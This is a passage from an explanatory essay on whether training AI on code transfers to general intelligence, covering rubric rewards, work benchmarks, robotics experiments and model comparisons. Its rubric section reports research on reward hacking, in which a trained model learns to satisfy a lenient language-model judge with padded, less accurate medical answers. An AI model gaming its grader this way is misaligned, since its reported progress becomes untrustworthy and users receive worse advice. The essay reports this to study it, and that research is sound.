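Guesses can be fairly accurate, though. A hospital that offered double pay at Easter can roughly predict what the same offer will do at Christmas, and companies often plan on such estimates. A simulation would only have to be accurate enough to teach something useful. Reed's argument is much stronger for things that nobody has tried, such as a new kind of product, than for the ordinary decisions that make up most work.

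Reed concludes that the data for most skills will come only from using AI throughout the economy, or from AI companies recreating parts of the economy, for instance by opening factories and recording the workers. Either would take years and a lot of money. Reed calls his claims "bombastic" and says that the one about missing data is partly a guess. He does not measure how much data a given skill requires. If he is right, mastering coding would not be enough for general intelligence, and Steinberger's automated engineer could not create "everything else" without data from other kinds of work. Such an engineer might still be a sensible first product, since someone has to build the systems that other industries will use.

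### Rubrics in place of tests

The most direct reply is to make a score for work that has none. In his 2026 talk, Karpathy said that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, and suggested a panel of language models could judge writing. Researchers now commonly make such scores with rubrics. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on medical questions. For each question, a language model wrote a list of criteria, usually guided by an expert answer. During training, a second model judged the attempts against these criteria.

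In the simplest version, the reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Grading by whether the answer passes a set of tests is the special case with a single criterion.

One question in the data asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give, in the first four hours, to a patient whose blood has become dangerously acidic. The reference answer calculates a total deficit of 780 units but recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly can harm the patient. Imagine a model that does the calculation correctly and then recommends all 780 units at once. The table scores this answer with the study's weights, first by a strict judge and then by a lenient one:

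| Criterion | Weight | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | Not met | Not met |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | Not met | Not met |
| Shows the calculation, then the lower dose | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Uses the patient's data correctly | 0.7 | Met | Met |
| Says the acidity is severe and calls for caution | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
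| Warns against correcting too fast | 0.9 | Not met | Not met |
| **Reward** | | **0.32** | **0.51** |

The lenient judge marks two criteria as met when the answer only half meets them, so a dangerous recommendation gets more than half of the available reward. If the other attempts scored lower, training would make this answer more likely.

Rubrics nevertheless worked better than a plain score. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. They tested it on 1,000 others:

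| Training method | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| RL, judge gives a mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| RL, judge compares the attempt with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| RL, rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| RL, rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| RL, rubric written by people | 34.8% |

In all three rubric methods shown here, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark, which worked better than adding up the criteria. The best result is 12 points above the plain mark, but most of that gain also appears when the judge just sees a good answer. Without a reference answer, the rubric did no better than showing the judge a good answer. Much of the benefit therefore came from experts who already knew what to say, and their answers are easier to get for a medical question than for how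 a company should respond to a new competitor.

HealthBench also scores answers by rubric, so the test measured much the same thing that the training rewarded. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a similar small model on medical and scientific questions, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models then checked the judges' decisions. Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met but all three checkers rejected.

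With the weak judge, that share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. By the end of training, most of the model's apparent progress was in satisfying an unreliable judge. The most common error, as in the bicarbonate example, was accepting a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15 and 28 percent and did not rise. GPT-4o-mini also judged the earlier experiment, but it gave overall marks there and may have been harder to fool.

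The second problem lay in the rubrics, and a better judge did not solve it. Strong judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, while strong judges who compared whole answers without seeing a rubric preferred the original's. The trained model covered more of the listed points, but its answers had become less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly asked whether something was present, so a long answer full of claims scored well. All the judges were language models, so neither verdict is certain, but they can't both be right about overall quality.

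Researchers are working on both problems. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step so the model never trains on the same list twice, and *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair weak rubrics before training starts. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which combining automatic checks with rubrics worked better than using either alone. Rubrics let models practice in fields without tests, but their scores are less reliable than those from a good test suite, and someone in each field has to supply the knowledge behind the rubrics. A developer who uses rubrics for medicine or law is training the model on those fields directly rather than expecting coding skill to carry over.

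### Learning on the job

Sutskever's preferred answer is a model that learns as people do. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours without anyone computing a score, because they can sense how badly they are doing while they drive. In RL, a value function does this by estimating how well an attempt is going before it ends. Sutskever thinks people have an extremely reliable one. People also learn mathematics and programming quickly, though evolution can't have prepared them for either, and he takes this as proof that some general principle of efficient learning exists. He said he had opinions about what that principle was but couldn't discuss them.

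Such a system would not know every job when first deployed. He compared it to a very bright fifteen-year-old who is eager to become a programmer or a doctor and then learns by trial and error on the job. Patel added that, unlike people, copies of a model could learn thousands of jobs at once and pool what they learned.

Reed agrees that models will have to learn from deployment, so on this point he mainly predicts that Sutskever's plan will be slow. He doubts that isolated AI researchers could invent the learner, because they lack the realistic variety of problems they would need to compare learning methods. But a laboratory has many problems available, including software, mathematics, games and the contents of a very large library. It could pick the method that learns an unfamiliar programming language or game from the fewest examples. The disagreement is then about whether a method chosen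 this way would also learn to negotiate with a supplier. This is again the question of transfer, but about the ability to learn rather than a particular skill.

Deployment may also be easier than Reed thinks. One reader replied to his essay that companies will keep introducing AI in the industries where this is easiest, and that each deployment will supply data for the next step. Coding agents are an obvious place to start, because AI companies use them themselves and see the results every day. Reed accepts this argument for coding and for some marketing, communications and legal work. But deployment data helps most with the kinds of work that AI companies do themselves. A hospital, for example, has good reasons not to share records of how its staff treat patients.

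### Scores on professional work

GDPval, introduced in the discussion of office agents, gives fairly direct evidence that models have improved even at professional work that a computer can't score. Experienced professionals based its tasks on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Graders from the same field compare a model's result with a human's without knowing which is which. When OpenAI released the benchmark in September 2025, the best model matched or beat the human work on 47.6 percent of tasks. GPT-5.4 reached 83.0 percent about half a year later.

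That is fast progress on work without an automatic check, so the simplest form of the objection is wrong. But the progress may still have required practice. OpenAI could have hired professionals to write similar tasks with rubrics, and we can't tell from its scores how much of the gain came from doing so.

Results on a much harder test suggested the opposite. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 complete projects, most of them from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Each project includes the brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The professionals took 28.9 hours on average, more than twice as long as in earlier similar benchmarks. Trained evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as commissioned work. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of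 the projects, or about six.

This figure is a year old and predates several generations of models, so it doesn't show how much freelance work an agent could complete today. The reasons for failure are more informative. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required talking to people or waiting to see whether the work succeeded, and they checked that each brief contained enough information. Unstated preferences can't explain the low score, because the benchmark removed them as far as possible. The agents failed at long projects with many kinds of files even when they had everything they needed.

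The evaluation's researchers first tried rubrics, which listed detailed criteria for each project, but found that a design could satisfy them and still fall below professional standards. They switched to human evaluators who looked at the whole result, and these evaluators agreed with one another more than 94 percent of the time. So people could judge the work quite reliably without being able to write down what they were judging. A laboratory could train a model on such judgements, but collecting them would be slower and more expensive than running an automatic check.

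Models can also do poorly at tasks that have an automatic check, such as using a computer's visual desktop. The original OSWorld benchmark gives an agent a task in ordinary applications, and a script then inspects the machine to see whether the agent succeeded. In 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared time horizons across several kinds of task. Coding and computer-use tasks could both be scored easily and reliably, but the best models' horizon was an hour or more on many coding and reasoning benchmarks and only about two minutes for computer use, possibly because the agents had poor tools for working with a screen.

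Scores on the updated OSWorld then rose steeply, with GPT-5.3-Codex jumping to 64.7 percent. But when the harder OSWorld 2.0 launched in June 2026, the full-completion rate was only 20.6 percent. Karpathy's second condition may explain part of this history. Desktop work had been checkable for years, but models improved at it quickly only later, perhaps when companies decided it was worth training on. The low completion rate on OSWorld 2.0 suggests that this improvement doesn't automatically extend to harder desktop work.

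Benchmarks that grade finished work still leave out most of what a manager does. The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) therefore discusses some odder trials in an episode recorded in July: simulated vending machines, an "AI Village" whose agents organise live events, and a real café and shop whose AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and official paperwork. He considers these the best attempts so far to measure the gap between clean tasks and messy ones, and lists the nature of that gap among the four largest open questions in forecasting AGI.

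One of the first such trials was Anthropic's Project Vend, in which a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month in 2025. It lost money, partly because it gave discounts to customers who asked and sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. The work required no advanced knowledge. The model's training data surely included the rule that a shop should charge more than it pays, but the model had little practice at refusing a friendly customer. A second phase later that year went better, with newer models and better tools. These trials are too few and too different to show a trend, and one early mistake can decide a whole month's result.

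### Improvement on unfamiliar tasks

Two results from 2026 are harder to reconcile with the objection. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, run by the ARC Prize Foundation, was made to test learning rather than knowledge. It places a system in unfamiliar environments that resemble small computer games and gives no instructions, so the system has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the environments. The revised version of the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives a best score of 0.5 percent for the models available when the benchmark was released in March. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent on the standard harness in September.

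An improvement of this size in six months counts against the view that models can do only what they have already practised. It also weakens Sutskever's claim that they generalise far worse than people, or at least makes it outdated. The test environments are hidden, so a model can't have memorised them. But a company can build similar games and train on them, and a game is nearly ideal for practice in Karpathy's sense, because it restarts instantly and a computer can check who has won. The result is therefore better evidence about unfamiliar tasks than about tasks without a score.

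The software around the model also mattered a great deal. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context during a long attempt. Some of the difficulty was evidently in keeping track of earlier discoveries, which ordinary engineering could improve.

The other result concerns persuasion, which looks hard to score automatically. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The study is a preprint, but a donation is a much more convincing measure of persuasion than a judge's opinion of an argument.

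Reed's premise about data would nevertheless predict success at persuasion. Persuading someone in a written conversation consists of producing text, and pretraining data contains an enormous number of speeches, advertisements, quarrels and appeals for money. Developers also train chatbots on which answers people prefer, and learning to please readers may well help chatbots persuade them. The result refutes the idea that models need an automatic check to surpass experts, but it doesn't show how well they would do at work that leaves little text behind.

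Neither result is evidence that training on code caused the gains. The ARC scores come from different companies' finished models, which differ in data, size and training. A model that programs well could plausibly do well in an unfamiliar game by writing small programs to test its guesses about the rules, but the scores don't separate that ability from better reasoning or memory. It is harder to imagine how training on code would improve persuasion, and the comparison there was between AI and people rather than between models trained with and without code. GDPval comes closest to testing this, because OpenAI ran both general and coding models on it, and the recent gain came with a general model.

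## The physical world

A carer helping a patient out of bed has to see how the patient is sitting, feel her start to slip and react within a fraction of a second. Physical skills like this depend on perception, contact and timing, and practice on code seems to teach none of them. Trial and error is also riskier than with code, because the harm from dropping a patient can't be undone. The survey *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) describes code as discrete and symbolic, and movement as continuous, partly random and limited by the robot's body.

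The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that computers could already play a decent game of checkers but couldn't match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that perception and movement have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people do them without effort and underestimate how difficult they are. If that is right, people's difficulty with programming is weak evidence about what else a machine that masters it could do.

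### LeCun's case for world models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta in 2025 and founded AMI Labs. The company has raised $1.03 billion to build an alternative to language models. Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* presents it as an attempt to overcome Moravec's paradox. LeCun accepts that language models have become very good at writing code and that this will be useful in many applications. But he told Wired that "it's not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all", according to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

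LeCun explains why in an interview with James Manyika in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). A language model can give every possible next word a probability because the number of words is finite. This doesn't work for the next frame of a video because there are far too many possible frames, and earlier frames don't contain enough information to predict every detail. LeCun wants to train a network to find an abstract description that leaves out the unpredictable details, and to predict in those terms. Physicists similarly predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature without tracking individual molecules.

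A network like this could serve as a world model, predicting the next state of the world from the current state and a possible action. A robot could then compare sequences of actions before moving and choose one that leads to its goal, even in a situation it was not trained on. LeCun says that a pure language model does not search this way, so its developers have to train it for every situation it may encounter. He acknowledges that some newer systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose among them.

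LeCun's criticism of language models has varied in strength. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he called the industry's bet that they will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". In June he said that building better ones could be a path, but "kind of a slow way", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). On that second view, language models might be enough, but they would not be the fastest route. LeCun's own route is also unproven. He told Manyika that learning from video has turned out to be much harder than learning from text.

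### Poolside's reply

Warner and Kant expect a system that already reasons in language to learn vision and movement more easily, because language compresses what the senses take in and so forces a model to learn about objects and causes. Adding a new ability then mostly means learning to translate, for instance from a plan into motor commands, and should take far fewer examples, though they give no figures.

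An experiment at Meta bears on the visual half of this claim. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) pretrained 16 language models, each on 30 billion tokens of a single kind of text, such as code, law or literature. They then connected each model to the same kind of vision network and trained it on the same pictures. The models trained on code, mathematics or academic writing were among the best at questions about counting or spatial understanding. But so were those trained on text about the arts or food, which often describes how things look.

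The researchers also found that perception depended more than reasoning did on the vision network and the training with pictures. Training on code therefore seems to help a model reason about what a camera shows more than it helps the model see. The tests also used still images and required no movement.

A direct test of the claim about movement would use several models that differ only in their training on text and code. Researchers would give them the same recordings of robot tasks and count how many recordings each model needed to succeed at a new task 80 percent of the time. If the best reasoner needed ten recordings and the others needed a thousand, the result would strongly support Poolside's claim. Tests of commercial coding agents on robots can't show this, because those models differ in many ways and have also trained on images.

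### Programs that call robot functions

One way to connect code to a robot is to have a language model write a program that calls existing software for seeing and moving. If somebody tells a hospital robot to put the blue tray to the left of the sink, the model writes a program that locates the tray and the sink, then moves the tray. *Code as Policies* (2022), from Google, is an early example of this approach.

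1. The model receives some example commands, each followed by the code that carries it out, and then the new command.
2. It writes a program that calls an object detector to find the tray and the sink.
3. The program calculates a position, say 20 centimetres to the left of the sink.
4. It passes this position to a motion function, which moves the arm.
5. If the program calls a function that doesn't exist yet, the system has the model write that one too.

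The researchers demonstrated the method on several real robots. The model interprets "left" and does the geometry, but other software has to recognise the tray and control the arm.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CaP-X*, measured how much agents depend on such functions. They gave 12 models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, seven simulated tasks such as stacking cubes and inserting a peg. When they replaced the convenient functions with the basic ones that human roboticists use, average success fell. With the basic functions and only one attempt, no model matched the researchers' own programs, which succeeded 88.5 percent of the time on average. However, the researchers had been able to debug their programs first.

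Models improved when they could read the results of their program and try again. They did worse when they were also given raw camera images, but better when given a written description of what had changed in the scene. A system that combined these descriptions with a library of useful functions and several candidate programs at each step matched or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks.

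Fu and colleagues also used RL to train a small coding model in simulation. On a real robot arm, the model's success rate rose from 24 to 84 percent at lifting a cube and from 12 to 76 percent at stacking cubes. This partly answers the complaint about expensive trials, because failures in a simulator cost almost nothing. The model could transfer to the real arm because its programs called the same perception and motion functions in both settings. But a patient's arm is much harder to simulate than a rigid cube.

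### Programs that train a controller

If a robot has no motion function for a task, a coding model can help train one. *Eureka* (2023) used a language model to write the reward function for reinforcement learning, and the hyperagents later wrote one for a simulated four-legged robot.

1. The model receives a description of the task and the simulator's code.
2. It writes several reward functions. One for walking might add points for speed and subtract points when the body tilts.
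3. RL uses each reward to train a controller in the simulator, and a fixed measure of success scores the result.
4. The best reward and a summary of how it performed go back to the model, which writes new versions.

The repetition is necessary because some of the first reward functions don't run and others give poor results. In this method, a separate network, not the coding model, learns to control the robot from simulated contact with the ground or an object. A person supplies the simulator and the measure of success.

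Today's agents can run a whole training procedure themselves. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a large set of simulated robot tasks, includes a soccer match in which the agent controls two humanoid robots joint by joint. In one version, agents had a graphics processor, an RL library and an example of how to train. They trained a controller in 17 of 20 attempts and won four matches, all with trained controllers. In the version without these aids, agents wrote the walking movements by hand and won none of their 20 attempts. GPT-6 Astra, for example, won one match 10–8 with a trained controller and lost another 3–13 with a hand-written one. The two versions differed in several ways, so the processor alone may not explain the result.

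### Operating a robot dog

Coding agents can also help people use a robot that can already walk. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), two teams of four employees with little robotics experience tried to program robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. That team completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

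Claude helped its team most with connecting a laptop to the dog's camera and distance sensor, for which the online instructions were confusing and sometimes wrong. Neither team got its dog to fetch the ball by itself. The team with Claude told its dog to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the dog. The comparison is weak evidence because there was only one team in each condition.

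In a second phase of *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 did the programming alone, while a researcher plugged in the laptop and approved its commands. It took under 10 minutes to finish four tasks that had taken the earlier teams 181 and 361 minutes. Like those teams, it then failed to fetch the ball. It could position the dog behind the ball, but it couldn't reliably notice where the ball had rolled and adjust the next push. People had managed this with a handheld controller after some practice.

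An employee with more robotics experience did write a program that fetched the ball, so the task can be done with code. Ilie and colleagues think current models could probably do it with more time and better supporting software. They also say that Anthropic made no concerted effort to improve Claude at robotics, and attribute the progress to general scaling. If so, general training carried over to working with robots, but mainly to the parts most like ordinary programming. The experiment didn't require anyone to develop the low-level control that keeps the dog walking.

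### What a simulator provides

The *Embodied First Exam* also helps show which features of the physical world make robot tasks difficult for a coding agent. It contains 1,156 simulated tasks on 47 robots, and the researchers report results on 456 of the harder ones. In the standard setting, the agent has only the robot's sensors and usually can't start again. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, solved 34 percent of these tasks, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 25 percent and Gemini 4 Argon with 24 percent.

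For 391 of the tasks, there was also a setting with full access to the simulator. Wang and colleagues gave Astra some of this access at a time:

| What Astra could use | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Sensors only | 28% |
| Sensors and the exact state of every object | 45% |
| Sensors and unlimited restarts | 53% |
| Sensors, exact state and restarts | 68% |
| Full access to the simulator | 77% |

Restarts helped more than perfect perception, especially where the robot had to be precise. In 91 cases where an attempt had failed at a precise step, a plain second attempt succeeded 19 percent of the time, one with the exact state 21 percent, and one with restarts 36 percent. An agent can know exactly where a part is and still not know how to make it fit. In one standard attempt, Claude had to hold the front guard of a fan within 5 degrees of its axis, but held it more than 36 degrees off and then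 pushed the whole fan along.

Timing also matters. Of 54 tasks, most with moving objects or opponents, Astra solved 23 when the simulation paused while it was thinking and 17 when the simulation kept running. Claude's total fell from 10 to 4.

These results partly support LeCun. A simulator is a world model by his definition, since it predicts the next state from the current state and an action, although it is written by people rather than trained. Agents do much better when they have one. But the results also show that a system built around a language model can plan with a world model, so the two approaches could be combined. Nobody has an accurate simulator of a hospital ward with soft bedding and a frightened patient, and a learned model might be the only practical substitute.

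Code also explains only part of the agents' success. Wang and colleagues found that 61 percent of sampled attempts in the standard setting relied mostly on direct control, in which the agent sends a short series of movements, checks the sensors and then chooses the next series. Programs were more common when the agent had full access to the simulator, and nearly universal when the simulation kept running.

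### Robots trained on demonstrations

The main alternative to a coding agent is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Developers train it on many recorded demonstrations of robots doing tasks. A well-known example is π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence.

Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Make Code as Policy Great Again*, ran coding agents on five simulated tasks, such as folding clothes and stacking blocks, and listed the published scores of models trained for robots. In their own system, a coding agent first writes tools for complete motions, such as picking something up and placing it elsewhere. A second agent chooses a tool, looks at the result and chooses again. These are some of the average success rates:

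| System | Success |
|---|---|
| π0.5 | 18.7% |
| Simate-beta, the best learned robot model listed | 58.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, choosing each movement | 16.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with the tools | 52.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, choosing each movement | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with the tools | 60.0% |

Claude's lead over Simate-beta means little, because each agent had only 25 attempts and the robot models' scores come from a separate evaluation. The tools clearly helped, raising the average for four agents from 18 to 53 percent. One task accounts for much of this gain, though, and its tools included a ready-made procedure for part of the job. Without that task, the average rises from 22.5 to 42.5 percent.

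Code worked best when the model could look at the scene between motions. With the same tools, Astra and Claude succeeded 56 percent of the time when they decided what to do next after each motion, but 24 percent when they had to write a complete program in advance.

Learned robot models have more trouble when the scene changes. Ge and colleagues report that with randomised layouts, the models on the public leaderboard typically keep only 12 to 16 percent of their usual success rate. A model that normally succeeds half the time would succeed 6 to 8 percent of the time. Astra kept 87 percent of its success rate when it used a set of tools.

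In another simulated comparison, Fu and colleagues swapped the positions of objects. Averaged over three groups of tasks, π0.5 succeeded 25 percent of the time and their coding system 20 percent. When they changed the instruction to require moving a different object, π0.5 succeeded less than 1 percent of the time and the coding system 16 percent. The coding system was unreliable, but it could sometimes carry out the new instruction. Neither comparison took place in an unfamiliar home, where the objects, lighting and furniture would all be different at once.

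Models built for robots are still better at precise movement. In a pilot study for *VICTR* (2026), Astra controlled a two-armed robot through a program it had written, which sent the arms 30 targets a second and enforced safety stops. Astra always identified the right objects and made sensible progress, but the robot models were better at physical execution. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) describes a similar result from another study, in which Astra interpreted the task well but had limited precise control.

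Good planning sometimes makes up for poor perception. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes an attempt to put a flower into a vase. With one arm, Astra never saw the opening and dropped the flower beside the vase. With two, it moved the free arm until that arm's camera could see the opening, then inserted the flower. In the same study, Astra directed a real humanoid robot through existing controllers and succeeded in two of three attempts at handling objects and all three at turning and walking.

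Combining the two kinds of model is therefore an obvious option. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), Astra corrected the target and set up the contact, and π0.5 then carried out the movement. Together they succeeded at 48 percent of the selected tasks. Astra struggled when it had to coordinate a robot hand's fingers on its own. The combined system used about 12.5 million tokens per task and direct control used about 22.6 million, so both are too expensive for routine work.

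Across these studies, coding agents are good at interpreting a request, calculating positions, choosing the next motion and checking whether it worked. Balance, grip and contact between fingers still mostly depend on controllers trained on physical or simulated movement, or engineered for the purpose.

### Enough by itself, or a first step

If general intelligence includes physical work, the physical world is a serious objection to the claim that coding is enough. The most successful systems relied on perception, motor control or a simulator that came from elsewhere. Steinberger could reply that an automated engineer would build the missing parts. The soccer agents did train their own controllers, but they had a simulator to practise in. Where no accurate simulator exists, the engineer has to collect data from real robots, which practise far more slowly than simulated ones.

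The objection is much weaker against coding as a first step. A company can begin with software and collect demonstrations later, and a good coding agent would speed up building simulators and connecting hardware. Nobody has yet compared this route with one that starts from video or robots.

Neither Reflection's definition of its goal nor Brin's requires a body. LeCun sets a higher standard, using "human-level AI" for systems with all the capabilities of humans. He says that current AI doesn't come close even to animals in understanding the physical world. He also dislikes the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is specialised. At chess, for example, a $30 gadget can beat people.

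His objection also applies to work that doesn't involve robots. Someone who runs a chemical plant or plans a patient's treatment may never touch the equipment or the patient, but still has to predict what each intervention will do. These jobs count as cognitive work under almost any definition of general intelligence. AMI Labs plans products for industrial process control and health care, and these could eventually be compared with language models at the same jobs.

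## How coding specialists compare with general models

If coding is the fastest path to AGI, as Warner and Kant say, a lab that concentrates on code should gain general ability sooner, or with less computing power, than a lab that trains on everything. By late 2026, companies had released enough models for a rough comparison. None of the comparisons is a controlled experiment, but some have fewer confounding differences than others.

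### Qwen's coding model and its general sibling

Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next started from the same pretrained network as Qwen3-Next, a general model. The Qwen Team continued the pretraining on trillions of further tokens, including about 600 billion tokens of whole code repositories, and then applied fine-tuning and RL. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* compares the siblings on 20 tests, including these:

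| Field | Test | Qwen3-Next | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | LiveCodeBench, contest problems | 51.8 | 58.9 |
| Code | Aider-Polyglot, edits in several languages | 52.9 | 66.2 |
| Code | EvalPlus, short functions | 89.0 | 86.6 |
| Code | BIRD-SQL, database queries | 66.6 | 63.6 |
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro, many subjects | 80.9 | 80.5 |
| Knowledge | GPQA, graduate science | 73.5 | 74.5 |
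| Knowledge | SuperGPQA, graduate subjects | 58.7 | 57.5 |
| Mathematics | AIME 2025 | 69.6 | 83.1 |
| Mathematics | HMMT, February 2025 | 54.3 | 70.2 |
| Mathematics | HMMT, November 2025 | 68.1 | 75.6 |

The coding model scores an average of 10.7 points higher than Qwen3-Next on four competition mathematics tests, and about the same on five knowledge tests. Oddly, it beats Qwen3-Next on only six of the eleven coding tests. But the report gives no Qwen3-Next scores for repairing repositories, the focus of most of the extra training, so the comparison probably understates the benefit of specialising.

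The Qwen Team concludes that reasoning about code can transfer to mathematics. This is better evidence for Brin's remark about the two subjects than any he offered. However, the extra training also included web pages about mathematics, and the team did not train another copy of the network on an equal amount of other data. This makes the result hard to interpret, as it did CodePanGu's advantage over PanGu.

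Some of the gain may also come from test problems appearing in the additional training data. That data ran to the end of September 2025, when the problems from AIME 2025 and the February HMMT were already public. The November HMMT had not yet taken place, and the gain on it was 7.5 points, about half as large as on the other two. But Qwen3-Next also started from a higher score on the November HMMT than on the February one, which left less room to improve.

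The knowledge scores held steady partly because the Qwen Team used mostly natural data and kept synthetic coding tasks to a minimum, expecting that many of them would narrow the model's abilities. Specialising in code evidently doesn't have to damage a model that has already learned a great deal from text.

An older specialist, Qwen3-Coder-480B, did less well. It was the team's previous flagship for coding and has six times as many parameters as Qwen3-Next, a general model. Qwen3-Next beat it on all six tests of short functions, code reasoning and contest problems, but not at editing code in several languages. On those six tests, a better general recipe helped more than specialisation and size combined.

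The report includes no test of writing. Comparing OpenAI's two versions of GPT-5.2 doesn't make up for this, because OpenAI published no score on professional work for the coding version.

### Why benchmark scores rise together

A general link between coding and other abilities should also show up across many models. Epoch AI ranked models on each of its benchmarks and measured how well the rankings agreed. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Another passage on Epoch AI's page reverses the last two figures, but the difference is small either way.

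Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for the pattern behind these correlations. The method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation.

The first component accounts for about half of the variation. Its weights are all positive and fairly even, with 0.30 for graduate science questions, 0.28 for competition mathematics and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified. A model that does well on one of these tests therefore tends to do well on the others. The analysis filled in many missing scores using the five most similar models, which may make the pattern look stronger than it is.

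The second component is only borderline significant. These are its largest weights:

| Benchmark | Weight |
|---|---|
| The Agent Company, simulated office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse, desktop tasks | 0.37 |
| OSWorld, desktop tasks | 0.35 |
| Factorio, a factory-building game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT, predicting motion in pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME, questions about videos | −0.35 |

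A model with a high value on this component is good at acting as an agent and comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all Claude models from 2024 and 2025. The five with the lowest values all came from OpenAI. Epoch AI links the pattern to Anthropic's focus on agentic coding. But office and desktop tasks have the heaviest weights, rather than programming tests, so the component reflects agentic ability more than coding ability.

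The first component shows that coding ability and general ability go together, but this may not support Poolside. Larger models with more and better data improve at everything, so they would produce this correlation even if practice on code improved only coding. Epoch AI warns that training compute and release date strongly affect its figures. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order.

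A partial correlation estimates how much of the agreement between tests $A$ and $B$ remains after allowing for a common cause $C$, such as scale:

$$r_{AB\cdot C} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{AC}\,r_{BC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AC}^2)(1-r_{BC}^2)}}$$

If coding and law scores had a correlation of 0.73, Epoch's median for $r_{AB}$, and each had a correlation of 0.85 with scale, their partial correlation controlling for scale would be 0.03, so scale would explain nearly all of the agreement. If each had a correlation of 0.6 with scale, the partial correlation would be 0.58. The 0.85 and 0.6 are invented for illustration. Even a large partial correlation wouldn't show whether training on coding improved law scores, training on law improved coding scores, or a third kind of training improved both.

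Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on all tasks, so raising it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate but rise together because developers pay to improve each of them. Epoch takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, in which Anthropic's work on agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Even in the deep world, any training that raised the single ability would work, so Poolside would be right only if coding raised it more cheaply than the alternatives.

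Claude's uneven profile appears in later data too. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well at mathematics as expected for a model with a general score of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that, on this scale, most generations of Claude have been better at software than their general scores predict, and worse at mathematics. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general scores. Anthropic could have narrowed it by training more on mathematics, so the change is weak evidence about transfer.

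A strong general factor also differs from general intelligence in the AGI sense. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out that psychologists use the term for correlations between abilities, not for their number. A set of models could show a very strong general factor even if none of them could do most office jobs.

### Poolside's Laguna models

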